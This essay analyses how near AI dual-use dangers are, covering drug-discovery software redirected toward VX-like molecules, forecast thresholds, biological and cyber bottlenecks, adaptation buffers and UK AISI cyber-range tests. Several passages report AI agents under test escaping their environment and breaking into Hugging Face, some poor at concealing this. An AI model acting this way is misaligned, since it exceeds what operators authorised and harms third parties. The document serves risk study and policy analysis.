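# Dual-use risk from AI: are the dangers as close as public discussion assumes?

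## What dual-use risk is and what it means for a danger to be close

A tool or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The doctor who first made nitroglycerine studied how it lowers blood pressure, and Alfred Nobel later used it to make dynamite. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* to argue that most research can be misused, and that the potential for misuse is especially large in the life sciences. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use. Software that helps a chemist look for medicines can help someone else look for poisons, and software that finds flaws in a program can help an attacker as well as the program's owner.

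Dual-use risk from AI is the chance that systems meant for useful work contribute to harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident. By September 2026, people openly disagreed about how soon such harm could be serious. A Nobel laureate said American lawmakers had about a year to act, while the president of the United States called the danger a hoax. The disagreement is partly about the technology and partly the result of people using "danger" and "close" to mean quite different things.

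The meaning of "dual use" has changed over time. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s used it for technologies that underpinned weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials usually mean anything with both civilian and military uses. The broadest sense covers any technology with a good or harmless main purpose and a harmful secondary one. This sense suits AI best because it includes hacking and political manipulation as well as weapons.

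A pick-up truck is also dual-use on that broad definition, as Boulanin and colleagues admit, and the terrorist group ISIS favoured Toyotas. They give three reasons for treating AI differently. It lowers the skill that some sophisticated attacks require, it lets one attacker work at a much larger scale, and it may open up new ways of doing harm, which they illustrate with an experiment that used drug-discovery software.

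### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how somebody might misuse drug-discovery AI. The small company, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try misusing their own software.

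That software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule gains points for predicted activity against a disease and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the conference, the team rewarded predicted toxicity instead and steered the search towards substances resembling the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, MegaSyn produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data had contained none of these nerve agents. Many of the other molecules were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than VX.

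The medical and harmful uses are very close in this case. VX acts on an enzyme that is also a target for Alzheimer's drugs, and the company had already used MegaSyn to look for such drugs. Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

The experiment showed how little it takes to redirect a tool built for medicine. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, correctly notes that the team showed the redirection was easy and the search productive, but did not prove that the molecules were toxic. The phrase "more toxic than VX" described one model's prediction about molecules proposed by another. Nobody made or tested any of them, and the team did not check by computer whether a chemist could make them.

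Turning a list of structures into a weapon requires making the substance, producing it in quantity and delivering it, and software that proposes molecules does none of this. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice. Brackmann and colleagues add that chemists already know how to make the traditional nerve agents and that part of this knowledge is published, so an attacker would find an old agent easier to make than a new one. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought AI might still shorten the path to a weapon because it can generate hazardous candidates quickly. The experiment cannot settle this because it tested only the first step, proposing molecules.

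The team left technical details out of its published account, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins asks whether the work should have been done at all.

### Misuse and accident

If somebody had used the list to try to poison people, that would have been misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. An accident is harm that no person intended, caused by an AI system's error or by its acting outside what its operators had authorised. A self-driving car crash is a familiar example. A less familiar one happened in July 2026, when AI systems under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that stores code.

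Boulanin and colleagues define misuse slightly differently, as use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find harmful. Under this narrower definition, a government that builds a hacking system and then hacks with it has not misused it, because it intended that use, even though the harm is deliberate. The attacker's intention is the more useful test for questions of timing, because misuse requires a person who wants the harm, has access to a suitable system and can do whatever the system does not. An accident requires only a system with enough ability and enough access, and companies are supplying both for ordinary commercial reasons.

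A third category in the literature, structural risk, covers the effects of AI on society as a whole, such as unrest after large job losses. These effects may matter a great deal, but tests of models and records of attacks provide little evidence about them.

### The systems in question

MegaSyn did one job for specialists, but most of the current debate concerns language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write text and code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022, made them familiar. The same language model can discuss virology and debug a program for anyone with an account, so people worry that expertise will reach those who never had the training.

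An agent is a language model that is given tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and carries out many steps by itself. The Hugging Face intruders were agents. An agent may act on a mistake before anyone checks it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer leaves a person to decide what to do.

It also matters who holds the model. Some companies keep their models on their own computers, where they can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, which helps researchers and small firms a lot. But users can also train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot take it back. An open-weight model's abilities are therefore available to everyone from the day it is released.

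### What "close" means

When people say that an AI danger is close, they may be making any of three claims:

- **Capability:** an AI system can do the harmful task.
- **Use:** somebody uses an AI system for harm.
- **Serious harm:** harm above a stated threshold results.

(An accident skips the malicious user; the middle claim is then that a system does something harmful in the course of its work.)

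In 2023, days before a parliamentary election in Slovakia, an AI-generated recording spread online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. The candidate lost, but according to Boulanin and colleagues, it is still debated whether the recording decided the election. A headline that said "AI election interference is here" would have been true in the sense that AI could make a convincing fake and someone had used one. But the recording killed nobody, and the incident did not meet any of the thresholds that forecasters set for serious harm.

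It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude from the absence of a disaster so far that the capability is missing. That absence is weak evidence, because people with the means may lack the motive, be waiting, or have failed at a step that a better system would help them complete. Much of the disagreement about timing consists of one side citing a new capability and the other citing the absence of deaths, and both observations can be correct.

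### How bad is serious?

"Serious harm" has no fixed size. The lowest relevant threshold in the evidence on AI risk is 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Others are 100,000 deaths, one million deaths, and the death of a tenth of humanity, which today would be around 800 million people, or about sixteen million times as many as 50 deaths.

Forecasts on different lines do not compare directly. Every event that kills a million people also kills 100,000, so a consistent forecaster can never give the larger event a higher probability than the smaller one over the same period:

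P(more than 1,000,000 deaths) ≤ P(more than 100,000 deaths)

The inequality sets an upper limit on the probability of the more severe event, but no lower limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anna gives an 8% chance to an AI-enabled attack that kills more than 100,000 people by 2035, and Boris gives a 2% chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year. Anna could consistently give Boris's event a chance of one in ten thousand. Boris must give Anna's event at least 2% to be consistent, and may well give it 30%. So although Anna's figure is four times as high, we can't tell which of them is more pessimistic until both estimate the probability of the same event.

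The "or" in the lowest threshold adds to the problem. A cyberattack that stopped a country's payments for weeks might do $100 billion of damage and kill no one, which would meet that threshold but none of the others. An expert estimate of the percentage risk of catastrophe therefore means almost nothing unless it specifies the threshold, the deadline, and how large a part AI must have played.

### Warnings and dismissals in autumn 2026

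Few of the statements in the news in September 2026 came with all of that. They began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, publicly resigned. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the end of the 2020s. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by 10 September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

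On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace of development, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September, a date given by Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

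Hinton gave 2027 as a deadline for making rules and did not predict a catastrophe that year. He reasoned that AI has begun to design better AI, and that many researchers now expect superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human beings) in a few years, when they used to say thirty or fifty. Amodei's call did not give a date for a disaster either. Only Hubinger's warning has a threshold, a deadline and a probability, and it is his personal estimate. His 10% for extinction also commits him to at least 10% for every smaller AI catastrophe on the list above.

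Predicted dates became less clear as they were repeated. MIT Technology Review gives Coxon's own deadline as the end of 2029, but CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax': President Trump Pushes Back Against AI Alarmism* reports an industry insider's warning that AI could kill everyone "within a decade", which runs to 2036. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) uses "within the decade", which readers could take to mean either date.

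The dismissals were even vaguer. On Monday 14 September Donald Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. He likened it to the investigation into his election campaign's ties with Russia, and said that America must not lose the technological race with China. These arguments concern motives and the consequences of slowing down, not what AI systems can do. The same day, he conceded by telephone to a conference in Los Angeles that "we have to be a little bit careful". Brad Gerstner, who heads the investment firm Altimeter Capital, complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought hid a political agenda. More substantial doubt came from biology, where a fair number of scientists consider the existing safeguards against AI-designed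 weapons sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans favoured slowing down.

The dominant assumption in the news, then, was that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of the whole species, and that this was one to ten years away. The evidence could show that the dangers are nearer than that, that they are farther off, or that the answer depends on which danger one means. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, already leans towards the last view. It names biological weapons as the greatest worry, and says cyberattacks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence unless they open the way to something worse, such as a nuclear arsenal. On that view, a cyberattack that costs $100 billion could be quite near while one that kills a tenth of humanity remains remote.

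## Arguments that serious harm is near, and arguments that it is not

How soon a deliberate attack could cause serious harm depends on how many people want to carry one out, how many attempts they make each year, and how likely each attempt is to succeed. AI could change all three factors, by different amounts for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most arguments about timing address only one factor, so two people can both have good arguments and still disagree about how near serious harm is.

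### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that people make ten attempts a year at a biological attack that would kill more than 100,000 people, and that each attempt has a 0.03% chance of success. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance per attempt and n is the number of attempts. Ten attempts give about 0.3% a year, and the hundred attempts of a decade give about 3%. If AI makes each attempt five times likelier to succeed, the figures rise to 1.5% a year and 14% over ten years.

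If an attempt consists of planning, which succeeds 20% of the time, and laboratory work, which succeeds 0.15% of the time, multiplying the two gives the same 0.03% chance of success. An AI system that made every plan perfect would raise the 20% to 100%, which would multiply the risk by five. Even a more capable system could not raise the risk further, because laboratory work would be the bottleneck, a step that AI does not make easier and that therefore limits the total risk.

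| What AI improves (invented figures) | Success per attempt | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Planning, to perfection | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Laboratory work, tenfold | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| Both | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |

The limit of five is based on the assumption that better plans leave the laboratory work as hard as before, but the work may turn out easier or harder. A good adviser might steer a plotter towards something easier to make. But the people who get through the planning only because of AI are probably worse in a laboratory than those who could have managed alone.

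The most common argument that serious harm is near is that AI systems are improving very fast, with some measures of their ability doubling within months. The best reply is that a bottleneck limits the effect of this progress. Progress raises the total risk only through the steps that AI helps with, and once the plans are good, better planning adds no further risk. To decide between these arguments, we would need to know whether newer models make people more likely to finish the whole task, which a model's own test scores don't measure.

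### How many people would try

Very few people want to kill on a large scale, which may be our best protection. Tens of thousands of workers already have the practical skills to produce a virus in a laboratory, according to an estimate in War on the Rocks. None of them is known to have used those skills for a mass killing.

The argument on the other side is that AI helps far more people than laboratories ever trained. With invented figures again, suppose one person in ten million wants to kill on this scale. We would expect 0.01 such people among 100,000 trained workers, so probably none, but ten among 100 million chatbot users. The share of people with the motive has not changed, but the number with both the motive and the help has increased a thousandfold.

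This calculation assumes that a chatbot user with the motive becomes a real threat, but he may have no laboratory, money or patience. Even so, a rise in attempts should be visible early. At a 0.03% chance of success, more than 3,000 attempts would fail for every one that worked, and some of the people who failed would poison themselves, get arrested or leave traces online. A clear increase in failed plots would be evidence that serious harm is near, well before anyone succeeded. If the number of failed plots stayed flat for years while hundreds of millions of people used AI, that would be strong evidence against this view.

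### Where the bottleneck is

The computer security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the question of weapons comes down to how much a lack of knowledge holds attackers back and how much of the missing knowledge AI models can supply.

How near the danger is depends on the weapon. Rescorla recalls an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed plausible nuclear weapons from published literature alone. Getting the nuclear material would have been much harder, and a chatbot could not have helped with that. Knowledge matters more for chemical and biological weapons. Non-state groups have made and used the nerve agent sarin, and have tried to use biological weapons. Many of the starting materials are easy to get, but the laboratory techniques are difficult and sometimes dangerous to those who attempt them.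 Rescorla concludes that AI help with technique might be useful to such a group.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that people can easily learn such skill from a screen. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying an analysis from the Guardian, reports her view that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and never write down, was decisive even in states' weapons programmes. The best reply is that an AI system may be able to coach someone through mistakes in a way no manual can. So far the trial evidence favours Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, since language models did not make enough difference to novices' overall success in the randomised trial that War on the Rocks describes. If novices with AI finished the practical work far more often than novices without it in a later trial, that would be evidence against her view.

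This bottleneck may also be temporary. A researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, writing in War on the Rocks, says that a trained technician must for now handle any AI-designed virus, but expects automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s. A laboratory that carried out whole projects for strangers, without a person checking them, would remove much of the protection that the need for hands-on skill now provides.

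Obtaining materials is a separate bottleneck. Most of what a virus laboratory buys has routine medical uses, so an inspector cannot tell from the invoices what the laboratory is growing. The exception is synthetic DNA, which can be matched to a particular virus. The heads of the largest AI companies, among others, have signed an open letter asking for a law that would require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep records. The protection this bottleneck provides therefore depends on whether governments pass such laws. Trusted testers could measure this protection by placing suspicious orders and counting the refusals.

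A cyberattack needs no laboratory. *Do humans know when to stop?* (Nageswaran, 2026) reports the columnist John Burn-Murdoch's argument that AI becomes dangerous long before it becomes dependable. To replace a worker, it must be right nearly every time, but to be a serious danger it may need to succeed at hacking tasks only half the time. Arithmetic supports this. A system that breaks in half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five independent tries, while a system that gets each office task right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred without a mistake.

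Retrying is so powerful in cyberattacks because a failed intrusion usually sets the attacker back little. A failed laboratory attempt can waste months of work, so the argument applies poorly to biology. Even in cyberattacks, an attacker who has broken in can do $100 billion of damage only by disabling something vital, or a great many ordinary things, and keeping them disabled while people try to restore them. Rising damage per break-in would therefore be much better evidence that such harm is near than a rising number of break-ins.

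### Novices or trained teams

People who worry about AI and biology have two different attackers in mind. One is a novice who, with an AI system's help, might do what used to take years of training. The other is a trained team, perhaps in a state laboratory, that already has the people and equipment and could use AI to go further.

Enikos reports that Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, told the Guardian that trained teams are the more serious worry today. In her view, AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. She adds that, besides information, an attacker needs equipment, materials, experiments to check the work, and a way to produce more of the agent.

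The worked example shows why she could be right. Suppose that nine of the ten yearly attempts come from novices, each with a 0.01% chance of killing more than 100,000 people, and one comes from a trained team with a 0.21% chance. The total is still 0.3% a year, but the team accounts for 70% of it. Making the novices five times more likely to succeed raises the total to about 0.7%, while doing the same for the team raises it to about 1.1%.

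War on the Rocks places the danger between Lentzos's well-equipped teams and complete beginners. It rejects both the idea that AI will invent a civilisation-ending supervirus and the complacency of some biologists who think AI will add nothing to what the best experts can do. It argues that AI design tools are already better than experts at certain tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of known viruses. As evidence, it cites that about one in a thousand newly designed proteins worked as intended in 2022, so one person could not make meaningful progress in a year. By 2025, with AI tools, about half worked, so a small team could make progress at low cost.

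Whole viruses are harder to design. When a Stanford team used AI to design new ones, with viruses that infect humans deliberately left out of the training data, about 5% of the designs were viable, and all of those were at least 92% identical to an existing virus. Enikos also treats entirely new pathogens as a more distant danger, open only to very specialised teams. The near-term worry is therefore an altered version of a known pathogen, which is why the War on the Rocks article argues that the best defence is the ability to stop pandemics of viruses we already know.

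The two worries call for different precautions. If novices are the danger, it makes sense for companies to train their chatbots to refuse certain questions. Skilled users rely more on specialised tools that predict how proteins fold or generate genetic sequences, and these cost a fraction as much to develop as a leading chatbot. The War on the Rocks author therefore expects that slowing development of the largest models would do little against biological threats, although it might help against cyberattacks.

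One good objection to putting trained teams first is that states have long been able to make biological weapons and have usually had strong reasons not to use them, since disease crosses borders and a victim may retaliate. AI could make a state laboratory far more capable without bringing an attack any closer. Motives are also hard to judge from outside. Enikos reports that Anthropic found scientists using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, but legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. Trials that gave novices and trained biologists the same AI systems and harmless tasks could show which group gains more skill, but not who would use that skill to cause harm.

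### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument that serious harm is not near comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took a long time to have their effects. New methods have to become products, which people and organisations then have to adopt, and there is a limit to how fast each stage can go. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They also see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies.

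In their newsletter, which now has the same name as the essay, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they did not mean to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. But Narayanan does apply the argument to harm as well as benefit, saying in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that many bottlenecks stand between rising capability and its effects, "both good and bad".

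Slow adoption is a weak argument that deliberate misuse is a distant danger, because a company has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can use AI widely, whereas an attacker can start using it immediately. Its proponents do not rest their case on it either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that the danger of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

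Slow adoption may even bring the danger closer, because most defenders are organisations. If a hospital takes three years to install better security and a criminal takes a week to download a better model, the hospital is exposed for nearly three years.

The argument works better for accidents. An agent cannot shut down a power station it isn't connected to, and cautious operators will take years to make such connections. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested and had not been released to customers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, because its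 abilities are so uneven. They now think that AI agents might soon make cyberattacks widespread and that this possibility warrants urgent action.

These are large concessions on timing in the field where serious harm seems nearest. But the two keep their general view. They argue that the summer's incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' bad behaviour came to light while they were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they did, which gave society time to react.

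*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's impacts may be gradual at first, but objects that this does not make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, since a process can start slowly and then speed up. If incidents over the next few years grow in small steps and outsiders catch each one early, Kapoor and Narayanan will look right. They will look wrong if a very damaging incident comes without smaller ones before it, or if investigators discover one that had gone unnoticed for months.

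### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use AI too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes systems that learn what normal activity looks like and quickly flag anything unusual, from a phishing email to a malicious DNA design. Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent the free programs, available for anyone to download for years, that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do, used them too, and the programs became a standard part of security work.

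They acknowledge that earlier transitions caused harm. Fifteen-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended today.

Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage at present and may keep it for some time. Both sides have similar tools and are likely to find the same flaws, but defenders must also write a fix and get everyone to install it. Programmers who maintain widely used software already receive duplicate reports from researchers who independently found the same flaw with AI, and a criminal could find it the same way.

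A more hopeful example is the browser Firefox, in which Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 flaws. But Rescorla notes that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had early access to the model. This gave it a head start that most organisations lack. AI could also remove whole classes of flaw by rewriting old software in safer programming languages. Programmers used Anthropic's Fable model to rewrite Bun, a large program, in the language Rust in less than two weeks. But so much new code is very hard for people to review, and Rescorla regards the security of such rewrites as an open question.

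Large technology companies may therefore gain an advantage over attackers while small hospitals fall behind, and a national average would hide this. The most useful measurement would compare how long ordinary organisations take to fix a known flaw with how long attackers take to exploit it. If hospitals and water companies were closing that gap, it would be evidence that defenders are gaining on attackers.

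### How long society has to adapt

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that open-weight models that can run on local hardware leave no chance to detect misuse or enforce safeguards. The counterargument is that these models lag behind the best ones, so defenders can see in advance what will soon be available to everyone.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, bases a strategy on this delay. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. Governments could perhaps track the few places that can train the largest models, but they have much less hope of permanently restricting a particular dangerous ability, because more and more people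 can afford to reproduce it.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which each advance in physics reduced the uranium needed for a bomb. At first, governments would only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Control would become both more intrusive and less effective. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

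Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing in the best models and spreading widely. Society should use this time to prepare, for instance by helping power and water operators improve their security, screening DNA orders, monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open copies of their models, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting dangerous capabilities.

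She does not say how long it must be. In principle, it has to last as long as the slowest defence that society cannot do without:

warning time + delay before copies spread ≥ time needed to build the defence

Suppose, with invented figures, that experts foresee a capability six months before it appears, copies spread twelve months after it appears, and the defence takes three years to build from the first warning. Society is then exposed for eighteen months. If people make ten attempts a year and each has the raised 0.15% chance of killing more than 100,000 people, the risk over that period is about 2.2%, compared with 0.45% at the original chance of success. Each month by which the buffer falls short adds to the risk, so even a partial extension helps. The same eighteen months would be much more dangerous with thousands of cyberattacks a year.

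Estimates of the delay between the best private models and open equivalents differ. Toner speaks of months or years, while Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months at most and think this makes investment in defence more urgent. It is also uncertain when the buffer starts. In 2025 Toner judged that it had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. If the capability arrived that year and copies take two years to spread, the buffer ends in 2027. If copies take only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, it has already ended. But if novices still can't do the laboratory work with AI's help, the capability that matters has not yet arrived and the buffer has not begun.

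Toner herself has serious doubts. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats might also arrive at once. If AI advances that fast, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also does not think the strategy would necessarily work against AI systems that escape human control, since people have experience with dangerous tools but not with machines more capable than themselves.

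Those who want strict, lasting control of dangerous models have a strong reply, which is that one successful attack could kill millions, so a strategy of letting the capability spread and hoping to be ready is too risky. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such control is brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it and leave society unprepared. Steph Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layered defences in place before AI-enabled biological weapons have been shown to work. That seems right whichever side one takes, because each defence finished early shortens the time still needed to prepare. We can judge Toner's strategy by checking, for each dangerous capability, whether the defence was in use before the open copy appeared.

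### Estimating the likelihood of misuse

None of these arguments supplies the numbers needed for the chain. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out a method for gathering evidence about those numbers. An investigator first names a system and a harmful use, then asks whether the system could be used that way (plausibility), how well it would work (performance), and whether people actually use it that way (observed use).

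At the plausibility stage, specialists act as attackers and try to get the system to do the harmful task once. They can do this before release, when nobody is yet at risk. A success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might have brought out the ability. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, in which investigators treat the misuse as plausible if the system comes close to doing the task.

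Performance concerns whether a sensible attacker would choose to use the system. It has to be reliable, cheap, easy to use and better than what he already has. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which attracted a lot of attention from policymakers. But the exercise did not test whether the chatbots were any better than Google, so Goldstein and Sastry think it is too early to draw conclusions about biological risk from it. Some harmful uses are easier to test. Two researchers sent letters, some written by people and some by AI, to more than 7,000 American state legislators, whose offices answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often. This suggests that AI could be useful to someone who wants to fake public opinion.

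Studies of observed use examine who the attackers are, what they use the system for and how often. Actual misuse can differ from what analysts expect. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that public encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing. Records of misuse are incomplete, however, because the most careful offenders are the least likely to appear in them. A year with little recorded misuse is also weak evidence about the next generation of models.

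Plausibility shows whether AI can help with a step in the chain, performance shows how much it raises the chance of success, and observed use shows how many attempts people make. The method does not yield a percentage. Some links will stay uncertain because the decisive experiment, such as giving a terrorist group a new model to see what it does, would be criminal and unethical.

Investigators can also assess only the misuses that somebody has thought of. Goldstein and Sastry deal mainly with people who use AI, not with agents that act on their own. Their framework would have helped judge whether a criminal might use OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, but it was not designed to predict that the models would attack it during a test without being asked.

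## Tests of what AI systems can do on their own

Capability tests measure what an AI model can do by itself on set tasks. They provide much stronger evidence about cyberattacks than about biology. Testers can safely let a model attack a copy of a company's computer network, but they can't let one make a dangerous pathogen, so in biology they mostly set questions and mark the answers.

### A 32-step attack

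The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models, often before their release. It runs some of these tests on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The best known, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

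In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a cyber range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment, and the April version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers.

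A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network the attempts would not be independent, because a failed attack may alert the people who run it. The Last Ones has nobody to alert and lacks the usual defensive software. It also does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended one. That uncertainty should reassure a bank more than a small hospital where nobody monitors the network at night.

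### What a doubling time measures

AISI also has a larger set of shorter tasks, each of which requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI sets that reliability at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expected it to succeed at 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

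The doubling time is how long it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. For the horizon to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the set, would take about 44 months at the slower rate and 26 months at the faster one.

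Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. In May AISI did not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks had become too easy to settle the question, because a model that solves all of them could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth after AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process.

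The direction of the trend is hard to dispute, but the exact figure also depends on some guesswork. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Leaving out any single model changes the doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. Other groups have found similar rates, though with the same kind of measure. AISI calculates 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests models on software engineering. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

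An AI system whose time horizon doubles, meaning it can complete tasks twice as long, is not necessarily twice as dangerous. A longer horizon makes a cyberattack more likely to succeed only while the length of the job is the main obstacle, and it is a poor guide to whether an attacker could do $100 billion of damage.

### A harder network

By the end of 2026 AISI had a much more demanding test, called Zero Energy. It had spent five months building the test with the American security company SpecterOps to resemble the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design without finding a complete path.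 AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

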